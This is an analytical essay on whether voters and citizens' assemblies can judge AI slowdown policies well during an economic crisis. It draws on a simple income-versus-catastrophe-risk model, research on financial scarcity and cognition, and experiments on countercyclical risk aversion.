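# Can democratic publics deliberate well about AI risk during an economic crisis?

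## The question, and when a changed judgment counts as a bias

Governments can slow the advance of artificial intelligence (AI) by requiring licences, delaying releases or banning some systems, and they can speed it up by subsidising data centres or removing rules that hold companies back. In a democracy, such policies ultimately depend on what voters will support. Voters may have to decide during an economic crisis, meaning a sharp, widespread fall in income, employment or financial security like the one from 2008 to 2012. Researchers have long studied how economic distress, the hardship or insecurity that a person or household feels, affects judgments about money, taxes and climate change. Very few have studied its effect on judgments about AI, so most claims about that effect are inferred from research on related subjects.

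In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence in the United States, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Fortune reported that it was unlikely to pass Congress (*‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). But some AI developers were asking for something similar. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called that month for models to improve less quickly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang recount the exchange in an essay proposing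 that a citizens' assembly set the pace (Landemore and Tang (2026), *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). They also give the main opposing argument, that if America slows down, China wins. In a YouGov poll, 71% of Americans said AI development is moving too fast.

People want AI slowed for different reasons. Some fear catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass death or loss of human control. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Others fear job displacement, the loss of work to AI or other machines. *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (ABC News, 2026) reports that hundreds of economists urged immediate action on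 AI's economic effects in July 2026.

It helps to separate the worry about losing jobs to AI from the worry about losing control of it, because a policy that addresses one may do nothing for the other. A ban on superintelligence would not stop existing systems from replacing clerks, and generous unemployment pay would not make a dangerous system safer. Someone who loses a job during an economic crisis also has a new reason to think about work, but no new evidence about whether a future machine could escape human control. A survey question about whether AI is "moving too fast" combines both worries.

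### Three kinds of crisis

An economic crisis could come from AI, investment in AI, or something else. Its cause affects what a sensible person would conclude about slowing AI.

In a displacement crisis, AI causes the job losses. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated in October 2026 that the transition to AI could displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. The estimate assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15% in developed economies (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). So in this forecast, the economy as a whole produces much more even though some people lose work.

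In an investment crisis, funding for AI runs out. Technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and if the expected profits do not come, lenders and shareholders lose money and construction stops. The Bank of England estimated that large technology firms were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said it makes stress more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to another.

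An unrelated crisis is one that AI did not help cause. The Bank also describes a possible starting point for this kind of crisis, the conflict in the Middle East, which has pushed up prices and interest rates by disrupting energy supplies.

One of these crises can lead to another. Briggs examined decades of American data and found that companies mostly automate when business is bad. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as secretarial work and machine operation, held steady in good years, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. In 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. Rosalsky (2026), in *What if an AI bubble bursts — and that accelerates AI job losses?*, applies this history to an investment crisis, in which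 a crash in AI shares could bring on a recession and the recession could push employers to automate. AI companies could then be failing while employers replace workers with AI. The evidence comes from earlier machines and mostly from routine work, so the claim that AI will follow the same pattern is a forecast. If it does, people who lose their jobs during the crisis will have trouble telling why.

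None of the three had reached the United States by December 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *The Employment Situation* (2026), put unemployment at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, with the number of jobs almost unchanged over the month (a fall of 6,000). But hourly pay had risen by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and part of the fall in unemployment came from people leaving the workforce, which shrank by a million, as Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. AI was not yet a large-scale cause of economic trouble. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that he and his colleagues saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026) contrasted this with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's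 CEO was wrong*. In Britain, the Bank of England found households and businesses resilient overall, though some had less room to absorb another shock. The question is therefore how publics would judge AI if a crisis came, and central bankers and economists can describe several ways in which one might.

### What counts as deliberating well

Most people form their views on AI from news, work and conversation, and express them through elections and polls. Governments and researchers have also created smaller forums for doing both. A mini-public is a small group of ordinary people, picked largely by lot, who study an issue and give a judgment. Organisers usually adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days or weekends and votes on recommendations, typically after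 hearing from experts and advocates. A deliberative poll surveys the same people before and after they receive balanced information and take part in moderated discussion. Participants do not have to agree, since the result is the change in their answers. That makes a deliberative poll more useful than an assembly to a researcher who wants to know how the discussion changed people's views, but less useful to a parliament that wants a proposal to act on.

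We can use four criteria to judge how well any of these groups, or a whole electorate, deliberates about AI. Participants should know what AI systems can do, what caused the downturn and what a proposed policy would change. They should weigh opposing reasons, so that those who want to slow AI consider the income and medicines that delay might forfeit, and those who want to hurry consider the chance of catastrophe. They should pay attention to long-term and unlikely harms, which people seldom think about in ordinary times and think about even less when they are worried about rent. And everyone should get a fair hearing, including people who speak without confidence, have just lost their jobs or cannot afford to take a weekend off work.

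The criterion about long-term and unlikely harms does not necessarily favor slowing AI. A group can seriously consider a 1% chance of extinction and still decide that the benefits of AI are worth the risk. Deaths that a delayed cure would have prevented are also a long-term harm. A group breaches the criterion by leaving remote harms out of the discussion, whether they come from AI or from slowing it.

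People ought to take their circumstances into account, so it would be a mistake to add a fifth criterion requiring a group's conclusions to stay the same in good times and bad.

### Why a changed judgment need not be a bias

A bias, in the sense that matters here, is a shift in judgment that the person's changed circumstances and the available facts do not justify. To see how much shift they can justify, take a person who favours slowing AI if

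> reduction in probability of catastrophe × size of the loss > income given up × marginal utility of income

Marginal utility is the extra wellbeing that one more unit of income brings. It falls as people get richer, so a hundred dollars matters more to someone struggling to pay the rent than to someone with savings. The rule is a simpler version of the one in Jones's model, where a typical person spends money on reducing AI risk until the marginal utility of consumption equals the benefit of spending another dollar on safety. Jones assumes that marginal utility equals c^(-2), where c is consumption, and the same assumption works here if the person spends what they earn.

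If normal income is c = 1, each unit of income has a weight of 1. If income falls by 20%, c becomes 0.8 and the weight becomes 0.8^(-2) = 1.5625. Each unit of income then counts for 56% more than before, even though nothing about AI has changed.

A numerical example shows how this affects a verdict. Suppose a policy would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.98%, a reduction of 0.0002, and the loss in a catastrophe is the person's own remaining life. Jones values that life at about 180 times a year's consumption, dividing the $10 million that American agencies commonly use as the value of a life by average consumption of $56,000. The benefit of the policy is then 0.0002 × 180 = 0.036, or 3.6% of a year's consumption. We can compare a person who expects AI to add 3% of a normal year's income to their earnings with one who expects AI to take the same amount away.

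| | Normal income | Income down 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on each unit of income | 1 | 1.5625 |
| Benefit of lower catastrophe risk | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Balance for slowing AI, if the person expects to gain 3% from AI | 0.036 − 0.030 = +0.006 | 0.036 − 0.047 = −0.011 |
| Balance for slowing AI, if the person expects to lose 3% to AI | 0.036 + 0.030 = +0.066 | 0.036 + 0.047 = +0.083 |

The person who expects income from AI favours slowing it in normal times but opposes slowing it in the crisis. The most they would give up for the policy drops from 3.6% of a normal year's income to 2.3%, or from about $2,000 to about $1,300. For the person who expects AI to take their income, slowing AI saves them money as well as reducing danger. The saving matters more once they are poor, so they favour slowing more strongly. Both can be thinking clearly, even though the same fall in income moved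 them in opposite directions.

This is why a poll showing that opinion on AI shifted during a recession would not, by itself, reveal a bias. It also suggests that a crisis has no single rational effect on public opinion. The effect depends on how many people expect to gain from AI and how many expect to lose, which varies with the kind of crisis. In a displacement crisis, people get direct evidence that AI can take their income, so more of them should favour slowing it. In an investment crisis, some will conclude that the promised income was never coming, so slowing AI would sacrifice less income. Others may conclude that the economy depends so heavily on data-centre spending that slowing AI further would do harm. A crash would also slow AI without government action, so a law might then add less safety than it would have in a boom. In an unrelated crisis, people learn little about AI, and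 the main change is that they give income more weight.

The weight of 1.5625 applies only to income that the person gives up while they are poor. If slowing AI would cost them money in ten years, when their income has recovered, the right weight on that cost is 1, as it was before the crisis. Using the higher weight for that later cost because they are poor today would be a mistake, and it looks like an easy one to make when judging a policy about long-run technology.

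### What the model leaves out

The model holds the size of the loss fixed while income falls, which is not quite right, because a person loses less wellbeing by dying if the life ahead of them is poorer. *The A.I. Dilemma*, an earlier paper by the same economist (Jones 2023), gives a way to check how much this matters. There, a year of life at normal income gives 6 units of wellbeing. With marginal utility of c^(-2), a year at income c gives 7 − 1/c, which is 5.75 at c = 0.8. So even if the fall in income were permanent, the loss would shrink by about 4%, while the weight on income would rise by 56%. Letting the loss vary would make the person who hopes to gain from AI slightly more opposed to slowing it, but would not change the overall result.

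The exponent of 2 matters more. Estimates for Britain and the United States average about 1.6, and at that value the weight on income would rise by 43% instead of 56%. It would rise by 25% with an exponent of 1 and by 95% with an exponent of 3. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a higher exponent makes society much more cautious about AI. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, an exponent of 1 makes it best to run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With an exponent of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. A higher exponent therefore makes comfortable people more cautious, but it also makes their caution more sensitive to a fall in income. Jones infers that people with little would be more willing to gamble with their lives for much higher living standards. That inference is deduced from the shape of a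 curve, and it compares people whose consumption is already at different levels. Nobody has shown that real people who suddenly become poorer behave this way towards AI.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that models of this family use a single parameter both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much existential risk humanity will accept. People may be relaxed about one and very strict about the other, which is another reason to be wary of relying on one number.

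The model also counts AI's benefits only as income. If AI leads to cures, slowing it means more people die of disease, and those deaths can be compared directly with deaths in a catastrophe. With an exponent of 2 and fast growth, Jones finds that society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% if AI only raises incomes, and up to 29% if it also halves the death rate. A recession would have little effect on the comparison between deaths, because it doesn't depend on anyone's income.

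The person in the model is also selfish, whereas many voters think about their neighbours' jobs or about people not yet born. Counting future generations can make the loss so large that a 20% fall in one's own income hardly matters by comparison. The model also takes the probabilities as known. Jones describes the annual risks in the 2023 paper as "completely made up", yet the results depend heavily on them. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, it is best not to run the AI at all, whichever exponent one picks. Reasonable disagreement about the danger can easily matter more than any effect of a recession on the value of money.

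### Three tests of bias

If a change of mind is not enough to show bias, a judgment still counts as biased when it rests on a factual error, when it changes in response to irrelevant cues, or when the person rejects it after reflection.

Factual error is the simplest test to apply when the facts are known. A laid-off worker who wants AI paused because they think it caused a recession that actually began with oil prices has made an error. So has someone who opposes a pause because they think it would switch off the software their employer already uses. The test is harder to apply where experts disagree. Researchers' estimates of existential risk vary so widely that nobody can show that a voter who puts it at 2% or 15% is wrong. Causes can also be mixed. If employers use a recession caused by oil prices as an opportunity to automate, a worker who blames AI is partly right.

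The test of irrelevant cues is well suited to experiments. Researchers can ask a random half of a sample to imagine a large repair bill, and then ask everyone about pausing AI. Random assignment makes the two halves about equally well off, so a difference in their answers cannot come from a difference in their finances. It shows a bias only if the cue is irrelevant, and a reminder of money trouble may bring to mind something true that the person should have considered. Better evidence would come from a cue with no bearing on the matter, such as the order of the questions or a photograph of a factory that closed long before AI could have affected it.

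Reflection is the test that relies most on people's own standards. A person who has had time, good information and a chance to hear the other side may look back at their first answer and say that it was panic or wishful thinking. Deliberative polls come close to measuring this, since they record the same people's views before and after. But a changed answer only hints that someone has rejected their first one as a mistake, because people also shift to please a group or because the briefing was slanted, so it is better to ask them why they changed their minds. The timing also matters, because someone who rejects their crisis-time view three years later, with a new job and savings, may be weighing income as a richer person does. To count as disowning the earlier judgment, they would have to reject it while they are still poor, or agree afterwards that it was wrong even for someone in their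 position at the time.

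## What money worries do to attention and reasoning

People who lose income in a recession might judge AI policy badly because, according to the scarcity hypothesis, being short of money captures attention and leaves less mental capacity for other matters. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir developed the hypothesis with colleagues in the early 2010s to explain why poor people often take expensive loans or miss appointments. They proposed that anyone short of money would start to do the same, whatever their character or schooling.

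The hypothesis is that an urgent shortage, such as rent due on Friday with too little in the bank, keeps coming to mind while a person is trying to do something else. The worry would use up some of their limited working memory, which holds information while we use it, and some of the limited self-control that keeps them on a task. They may then deal carefully with the rent and neglect whatever has nothing to do with it. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) divides this into two claims, a "bandwidth tax", which is a general loss of mental capacity, and "tunnelling", which is a shift of attention towards the shortage and away from everything else.

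A bandwidth tax would make it harder for someone behind on the rent to follow an argument about whether licensing AI developers would prevent a catastrophe. Tunnelling would make them less likely to think about such a catastrophe at all. The evidence for a bandwidth tax is mixed, and the evidence for tunnelling is weaker.

### Shoppers and farmers

Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, looked for a loss of mental capacity in two places. One was a New Jersey shopping mall, where they gave 101 shoppers a series of money problems to think about, such as how to pay for a car repair. Half the shoppers, chosen at random, were given modest costs ($150 for the car) and the rest high ones ($1,500). With each problem still on their minds, the shoppers did two short tests. One was Raven's matrices, a common IQ-test puzzle in which people choose the shape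 that completes a pattern. The other measured self-control by often requiring them to press the key opposite the one that came naturally.

Richer and poorer shoppers scored about the same when the costs were modest, but the poorer half scored much lower when the costs were high, while the richer half did as well as before. The effect was around 0.9 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and it equals 15 points on an IQ test. The poorer shoppers were not destitute, since the median household income in the sample was about $70,000 and the lowest about $20,000.

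Further experiments at the mall tested simpler explanations. Large numbers had no such effect in problems unrelated to money, so the poorer shoppers were not just nervous about arithmetic. Paying people 25 cents for each correct answer did not close the gap, and the poorer shoppers earned 18% less than the richer ones. The gap also remained when people finished the money problem before starting the tests.

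The other study followed 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, whose main income arrives once a year, after the harvest. Before the harvest, 78% had recently pawned belongings, compared with 4% afterwards. They solved an average of 4.35 out of 10 Raven's puzzles before the harvest and 5.45 afterwards. On a test of self-control, they were slower before the harvest than after (146 seconds against 131) and made more errors (5.93 against 5.16).

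Mani and colleagues could rule out some other causes. Sugar mills stagger the harvest, so in any given month some farmers had harvested and others had not, and the season cannot explain the difference. When first tested, 316 of the farmers had already cut their cane and were only waiting for the money. They improved just as much later on, which counts against exhaustion from the harvest. Another 100 farmers took the tests for the first time after the harvest and solved about as many puzzles as those taking them for the second time, so practice does not explain the puzzle scores, although it may have reduced errors on the self-control test.

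Mani and colleagues put the effect at about 13 IQ points and compared it to losing a night's sleep. They defined poverty as a gap between needs and resources so that it would cover people who had just lost their jobs. But neither study looked specifically at such people, so applying the finding to a recession has always been an inference.

### Does a shortage narrow attention?

The main evidence for tunnelling came from experiments that Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir published in 2012. In one, 68 people played a game called Angry Blueberries, in which they shot at targets for points. "Rich" players had 150 shots, or 15 per level, and "poor" players had 30, or three per level. Some players could borrow shots from later levels, giving up two future shots for each one borrowed.

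Poor players took longer to aim than rich players and, when nobody could borrow, scored more points per shot (2.31 against 1.67). When players could borrow, the poor borrowed shots equal to 24% of their budget, compared with 2% for the rich, and this borrowing lowered their scores. Shah and colleagues concluded that scarcity had made the poor players concentrate on the current level and neglect later ones.

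tho Pesch and colleagues found the same patterns in the data but explained them by the rules of the game. Early shots on a level score better because more targets are left to hit. Players averaged 2.81 points on their first shot and 1.80 on their third, and the rich averaged only 0.69 on their fifteenth. The poor had just three shots, so they never took the bad ones. On the first three shots the two groups scored about the same, and when Shah and colleagues repeated the game in 2019 with 974 players, the sample was large enough to rule out a meaningful difference.

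Borrowing has a similar explanation. Players could borrow only once they had run out of shots with targets still standing, which happened to poor players on 45% of levels and to rich players on 2%. Given the chance, rich players always borrowed, while poor players did so 69% of the time.

Only 40% of the rich players got that chance, and they may have been unusual, so the last comparison is shaky. For that reason, tho Pesch and colleagues ran a version in which 174 new players each received ten offers of insurance against a future loss of points. Eight of the offers were worth taking and two were scams. If scarcity makes people neglect the future, the poor players should have accepted fewer of the good offers. They accepted 4.74 on average, compared with 4.92 for the rich players, and they fell for fewer of the scams.

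A defender of tunnelling could reply that insurance is a money matter, which a poor person would be thinking about anyway. Pesch and colleagues answer that the theory doesn't clearly define what falls inside the tunnel, and researchers who can decide this afterwards can explain any result. They know of no other experiment that demonstrates the neglect. In an eye-tracking study, for instance, people with a small budget spent more of their time looking at menu prices and less looking at a discount notice, but they asked for the discount just as often as people with more to spend.

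The missing definition also makes tunnelling a poor guide to opinion on AI. A worker worried about the rent might pay closer attention than before to AI's threat to jobs, but ignore the risk of humans losing control over AI, which is not obviously about money. Using tunnelling to predict that a recession will make people forget about catastrophic AI risk requires evidence that scarcity makes people neglect things, and the blueberry game does not provide it.

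### How big the effect is

The bandwidth tax has had a more complicated history. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 published scarcity studies and reported "some strong successes and other undeniable failures". They gave no overall success rate because the studies covered topics as varied as pain, materialism and the division of resources. A failed experiment on materialism is weak evidence about whether money trouble weakens reasoning, so the audit is more useful as a warning against trusting any single scarcity study than as a test of the hypothesis. Shah, Mullainathan, Shafir and Jiaying Zhao, who co-wrote the farmer study, replied in 2023 that the audit had mischaracterised the field.

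The largest meta-analysis on this question, *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* (de Almeida, Scott and colleagues, 2024), combined 256 results from 29 datasets covering 111,852 people. On average, people short of money scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive measures when the studies did not account for education. Accounting for education shrank the gap to 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.30.

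The larger gap includes long-term harm from poverty, because growing up poor can cut a person's schooling short. But a recession does not take away the schooling a 45-year-old already has, so the smaller gap of 0.15 is the better guide to a crisis. This smaller gap does not grow much with the severity of the hardship. After accounting for education, the same estimates imply a gap of about 0.16 for people between the 21st and 35th percentiles of income or a similar measure, and about 0.21 for the poorest fifth.

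Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance*, used a stricter standard. They included only experiments and natural experiments in which people's actual finances changed before the test, which left 26 results from 14 studies. Having more money raised scores by 0.06 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.18. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, was 1.35, close to even. When they analysed the data in 33 different ways, only six gave evidence in either direction.

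These effect sizes are easier to understand as comparisons between people. The comparisons below assume that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread.

| Source of estimate | Gap in standard deviations | Overlap between the two groups' scores | Chance that a random better-off person outscores a random hard-pressed one | Gap in IQ points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mani and colleagues, mall shoppers (lowest figure) | 0.88 | 66% | 73% | 13 |
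| de Almeida and colleagues, ignoring education | 0.43 | 83% | 62% | 6 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, accounting for education | 0.15 | 94% | 54% | 2 |
| Szecsi and colleagues, real changes in money | 0.06 | 98% | 52% | 1 |

With a gap of 0.15 standard deviations, guessing that the better-off person in a pair has the higher score is only slightly more reliable than tossing a coin. If a deep recession pushed an extra 20% of adults into hardship and lowered each of their scores by that amount, the national average would fall by 0.03 standard deviations, or less than half an IQ point.

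An average gap of 0.15 could mean that everyone in hardship thinks slightly less well, or that most are unaffected and a few, perhaps those facing eviction, can hardly concentrate at all. An assembly with several such people would have a problem that the average does not reveal.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly because they have compared different things under the name of scarcity. Surveys that compare poor people with rich people also pick up other differences between them, including health and schooling. Causation may also run the other way, since people who find reasoning difficult tend to earn less. In the analysis by de Almeida and colleagues, the gap in purely correlational studies drops from 0.33 to about 0.01 after adjusting for education. Experiments and natural experiments show larger gaps, so they seem to account for most of the 0.15 that remains.

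The mall experiment used priming, which means bringing an idea to mind before a test. It did not make anyone poorer. The poorer shoppers did as well as the richer ones when they had a $150 repair in mind, but if poverty imposed a constant burden, they should have done worse even then. The study therefore measured the effect of thinking about a bill one would struggle to pay, which could be large but last only a few minutes. Priming studies cannot measure how often people have such thoughts, which may be rarely in ordinary life or all day in a recession.

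Studies of payday and harvest involve real money, but people know when to expect it. Someone who knows that wages arrive on the 30th may plan around the date and feel no richer when it comes. Szecsi and colleagues found moderate evidence that payday makes no difference. For harvests, the results vary so much that the pooled estimate could be a large benefit or a large harm. Harvests also change people's work, sleep and stress. The Tamil Nadu study tried to account for some of these changes, but critics disputed its methods within months, and later harvest studies got different results.

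Randomised cash transfers avoid most of these problems because chance decides who gets the money. *Does alleviating poverty increase cognitive performance?* (Szaszi, Palfi and colleagues, 2023) used a trial in Monrovia, Liberia, in which poor young men drew lots for $200, about three months' income. A few weeks later, the men took tests of memory and self-control, such as repeating strings of digits and naming the direction of arrows. On an index combining six measures from these tests, the 251 winners scored slightly higher than the 222 men who had missed out, by 0.13 standard deviations. A year later the difference was 0.08. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Szaszi and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 4,750 participants to get strong evidence for an effect this small.

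A cash transfer is a limited test of the scarcity hypothesis. A quarter of the men in Monrovia had been homeless in the two weeks before the trial, and on average they went to bed hungry more than one night a week. A single payment of $200 may not have ended the worries that, according to the hypothesis, impair thinking. It may even have reminded some of the men how much more they needed. Other interventions have done better. In India, workers who received almost a month's wages early made fewer attention errors than workers still waiting for theirs. Another study found that paying off poor people's debts improved their performance, and that reducing the number of debts helped most, which would make sense if the strain comes from keeping track of several creditors.

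None of this research reproduces what a recession does. Trials give people money, because no ethics board would let researchers take it away, and losing an income may not be the reverse of gaining one. A recession also makes people unsure of next month's income. Szecsi and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty might do more damage than the shortage of money, but the studies they collected could not test it. A study of Brazilian farmers by Guilherme Lichand and Anandi Mani offers tentative support for this idea. de Almeida and colleagues cite it as evidence that drought narrows attention, while Szecsi and colleagues count it as a failure to reproduce the harvest effect. Both descriptions could be right, since a drought threatens a farmer's future income, while the farmer expects a harvest payment. If uncertainty is the main cause, 0.06 is too low an estimate for people who fear losing their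 jobs.

### From test scores to civic judgment

Applying these results to decisions about AI requires a further inference, because the tests are so unlike deliberation. In the tests, a person completes patterns or names the direction of arrows, alone and usually within minutes. In a citizens' assembly, the same person has several days, can reread a briefing, and can ask an expert to explain it again. Other members will remember what they have forgotten. This should make a small loss of working memory less harmful. But an assembly demands attention for hours at a time, and a worry that barely affects someone during a short puzzle could affect them more over a long afternoon. Voters who never attend an assembly get none of this help and have to fit their thinking about AI around everything else.

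The mall results suggest that opening a session on AI with forecasts of job losses could distract members who are short of money, much as the $1,500 repair did, just before they hear the evidence on catastrophic risk. Organisers could check this by changing the order of the sessions for a random half of the groups and then testing what people in all the groups had understood. Paying members to attend is unlikely to improve their reasoning much if $200 in Monrovia did not, though it may allow them to come.

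Reduced mental capacity also would not necessarily move opinion on AI in one direction. A distracted person may miss the argument that advanced systems could escape human control, which would make slowing AI look less urgent, or the argument that delay would hold back new medicines, which would make slowing AI look less harmful. Money worries could therefore produce more factual errors, one of the tests of bias, without moving the public as a whole towards either side. Opinion would shift predictably only if people in hardship made one kind of error more often than the other, and tests with arrows and digits cannot show whether they do. De Almeida and colleagues excluded measures of risk-taking from their analysis for the related reason that how much risk it is sensible to take depends on how much money a person has.

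A large American trial measured political attention, which is closer to the subject than digit strings are. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on political participation or engagement. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the usual difference in turnout between richer and poorer people. Political preferences also hardly changed.

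Some participants who avoided politics said in interviews that they lacked the mental bandwidth for it, according to *Key Findings*, a summary by OpenResearch, the laboratory that ran the trial. (Its founder is Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*.) People gave this reason whether they were getting $1,000 or $50, and they also mentioned anger, division and disillusionment. Almost all of those who received $1,000 said it had not changed their political involvement. These findings count against the idea that relieving financial strain frees people to follow public affairs. They are weaker evidence about what happens when strain suddenly increases, because the participants already had low incomes when the trial began and the money only made them better off.

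The trial did find that people who received the larger payments became more favourable towards their state's governor, who had not provided the money. This change has little to do with reasoning capacity. OpenResearch suggests that the cash improved their mood and that they gave the governor some of the credit. If a fall in income has the opposite effect, people might become more hostile to whoever is in charge, including the officials and companies responsible for AI, even if they reason as well as before.

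## How recessions change willingness to take risks

A recession could change people's views on AI by changing how much risk they will accept, even if they reason as well as before. Economists use the term countercyclical risk aversion for the idea that people become less willing to take risks in downturns and more willing in booms. It began as an assumption in models of share prices, which swing by more than changes in wealth can easily explain. If investors demand a higher return for taking risks during a slump, prices will fall further. There was little direct evidence that individuals behave this way until after the 2008 crash.

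The evidence that recessions make people more cautious is much weaker outside finance, and slowing AI is not obviously the cautious choice. We therefore can't conclude that a public in recession would want to slow AI.

### Measuring willingness to take risks

The simplest way to measure willingness to take risks is to ask people about it. In the American Survey of Consumer Finances, people choose one of four statements, ranging from taking substantial financial risks in the hope of substantial returns to taking no financial risks at all. But someone may pick a cautious answer because they expect shares to fall, even if they are no more averse to risk than before.

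A certainty equivalent avoids this problem by fixing the odds. Suppose a coin toss pays €10,000 for heads and nothing for tails, so it is worth €5,000 on average. If a person would swap the toss for a guaranteed €3,000 but not for anything less, their certainty equivalent is €3,000. They give up €2,000 on average to avoid the risk. A more cautious person might settle for €1,500. Everyone knows the odds of a coin toss, so pessimism about the stock market cannot explain the difference.

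Researchers can also look at what people do with their own money. Those choices have real consequences but are the hardest to interpret, since a person with few shares may dislike risk, expect poor returns or just not have got round to buying more.

The methods agree only weakly. Among the Italian bank clients in *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013), the correlation between a survey scale and the certainty equivalent was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two studies of the same crisis can therefore disagree just because they used different measures.

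### Bank clients and a horror film

Guiso and colleagues happened to have measured risk attitudes before the crash. In the summer of 2007, interviewers questioned 1,686 clients of a large Italian bank, and in June 2009 they put the same questions to the 666 who agreed to a second interview. One question, modeled on a television game show, measured the client's certainty equivalent, the smallest sure sum the client would accept instead of a gamble. The client imagined a room with two doors, one hiding €10,000 and the other nothing, and a service door that led to a known sum. The interviewer raised the sum from €100 until the client took it.

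The average certainty equivalent fell from €4,027 to €2,785. The median fell from €4,000 to €1,500, though this is only two steps down the interviewer's list of sums. On the survey scale, the share choosing "low return and no risk" rose from 16% to 43%. Bank records showed that clients who had become more risk averse sold more of their risky assets after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

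Getting poorer does not seem to explain why the Italian clients became more cautious, although it is what changes a person's decision in the simple model of weighing income against AI risk. Clients who held only government bonds and other safe assets became just as cautious, on average, as those who held shares. So did pensioners and public employees, whose incomes were secure at the time. The only sign that losses mattered was that certainty equivalents fell further among clients with very large losses.

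Guiso and colleagues suspected that fear makes people less willing to take risks, and tested this on 249 students at Northwestern University. About half, chosen at random, watched five minutes of the 2005 horror film *Hostel*, in which a young man is tortured in a basement. The students' certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum they considered as good as a risky gamble, was 27% ($672) lower among those who watched. Among students who disliked horror films, it was $1,744 for those who watched and $2,876 for those who did not. Among students who liked horror films, it was about $2,560 in both groups. The analysis left out 27 students who skipped the film within the first minute. They were probably the most easily frightened, so the true effect may be larger.

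The students' extra caution was a bias by the test of irrelevant cues, because a torture scene has no bearing on the value of a coin toss. The bank clients' caution is harder to classify, because nobody measured their fear and people who have just watched banks fail have learned something about how often disasters happen. A worker who might soon be laid off also has a good reason to avoid extra gambles. But a pensioner with a safe income doesn't, and the odds in the game were the same in both years, so it is hard to justify the whole change.

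### Traders, students and a real crash

*Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion* (Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues, 2014) tested whether thinking about a crash changes people's willingness to take risks, apart from the crash's financial consequences. At a trade fair, the researchers showed 162 finance professionals a chart of either a soaring or a collapsing stock market and asked how they would invest in those conditions. Each person then received 200 Swiss francs and could stake any part of it on a bet with an even chance of returning two and a half times the stake or nothing. One in five, drawn at random, kept the proceeds. Those shown the boom staked 58% of their money, and those shown the crash staked 45%. When the odds were unknown, the figures were 50% and 42%.

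The professionals who saw the crash also reported more fear, and the more fearful people staked less. But controlling for reported fear only shrank the gap between boom and bust across the two bets from 9.8 percentage points to 8.6. Either fear explained little of the gap or a single question measured it too crudely. A further experiment gives more support to the idea that fear reduces risk-taking. Participants took fewer risks when they expected painful electric shocks than when they expected mild ones, and the expectation mattered more than the shock itself.

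In *Countercyclical risk aversion*, Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann repeated the test with students, and the charts did not change how much the students invested. The charts also caused no consistent emotional reaction, and more fearful students did not invest less.

Huber, Huber and Kirchler (2020), in *Market shocks and professionals' investment behavior*, ran an investment experiment in December 2019 and repeated it with new participants in the second half of March 2020, as share prices collapsed in the Covid crash. Across both rounds, 315 finance professionals and 498 students took part. The professionals put 77% of their money into a risky asset before the crash and 68% during it, while the students' choices did not change. Huber and colleagues suggest that the crash made less of an impression on the students because they had less money in the market and paid less attention to it.

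If they are right, students can become more cautious when something frightens them, as the horror film did, but a falling share price does not frighten them. Ordinary voters probably resemble the students in this respect. Redundancies at the largest employer in town might affect voters as a crash affects a trader. No experiment has tested this, though, and Koenig-Kersting and Trautmann found no link between fear and investment among their students, which counts against it.

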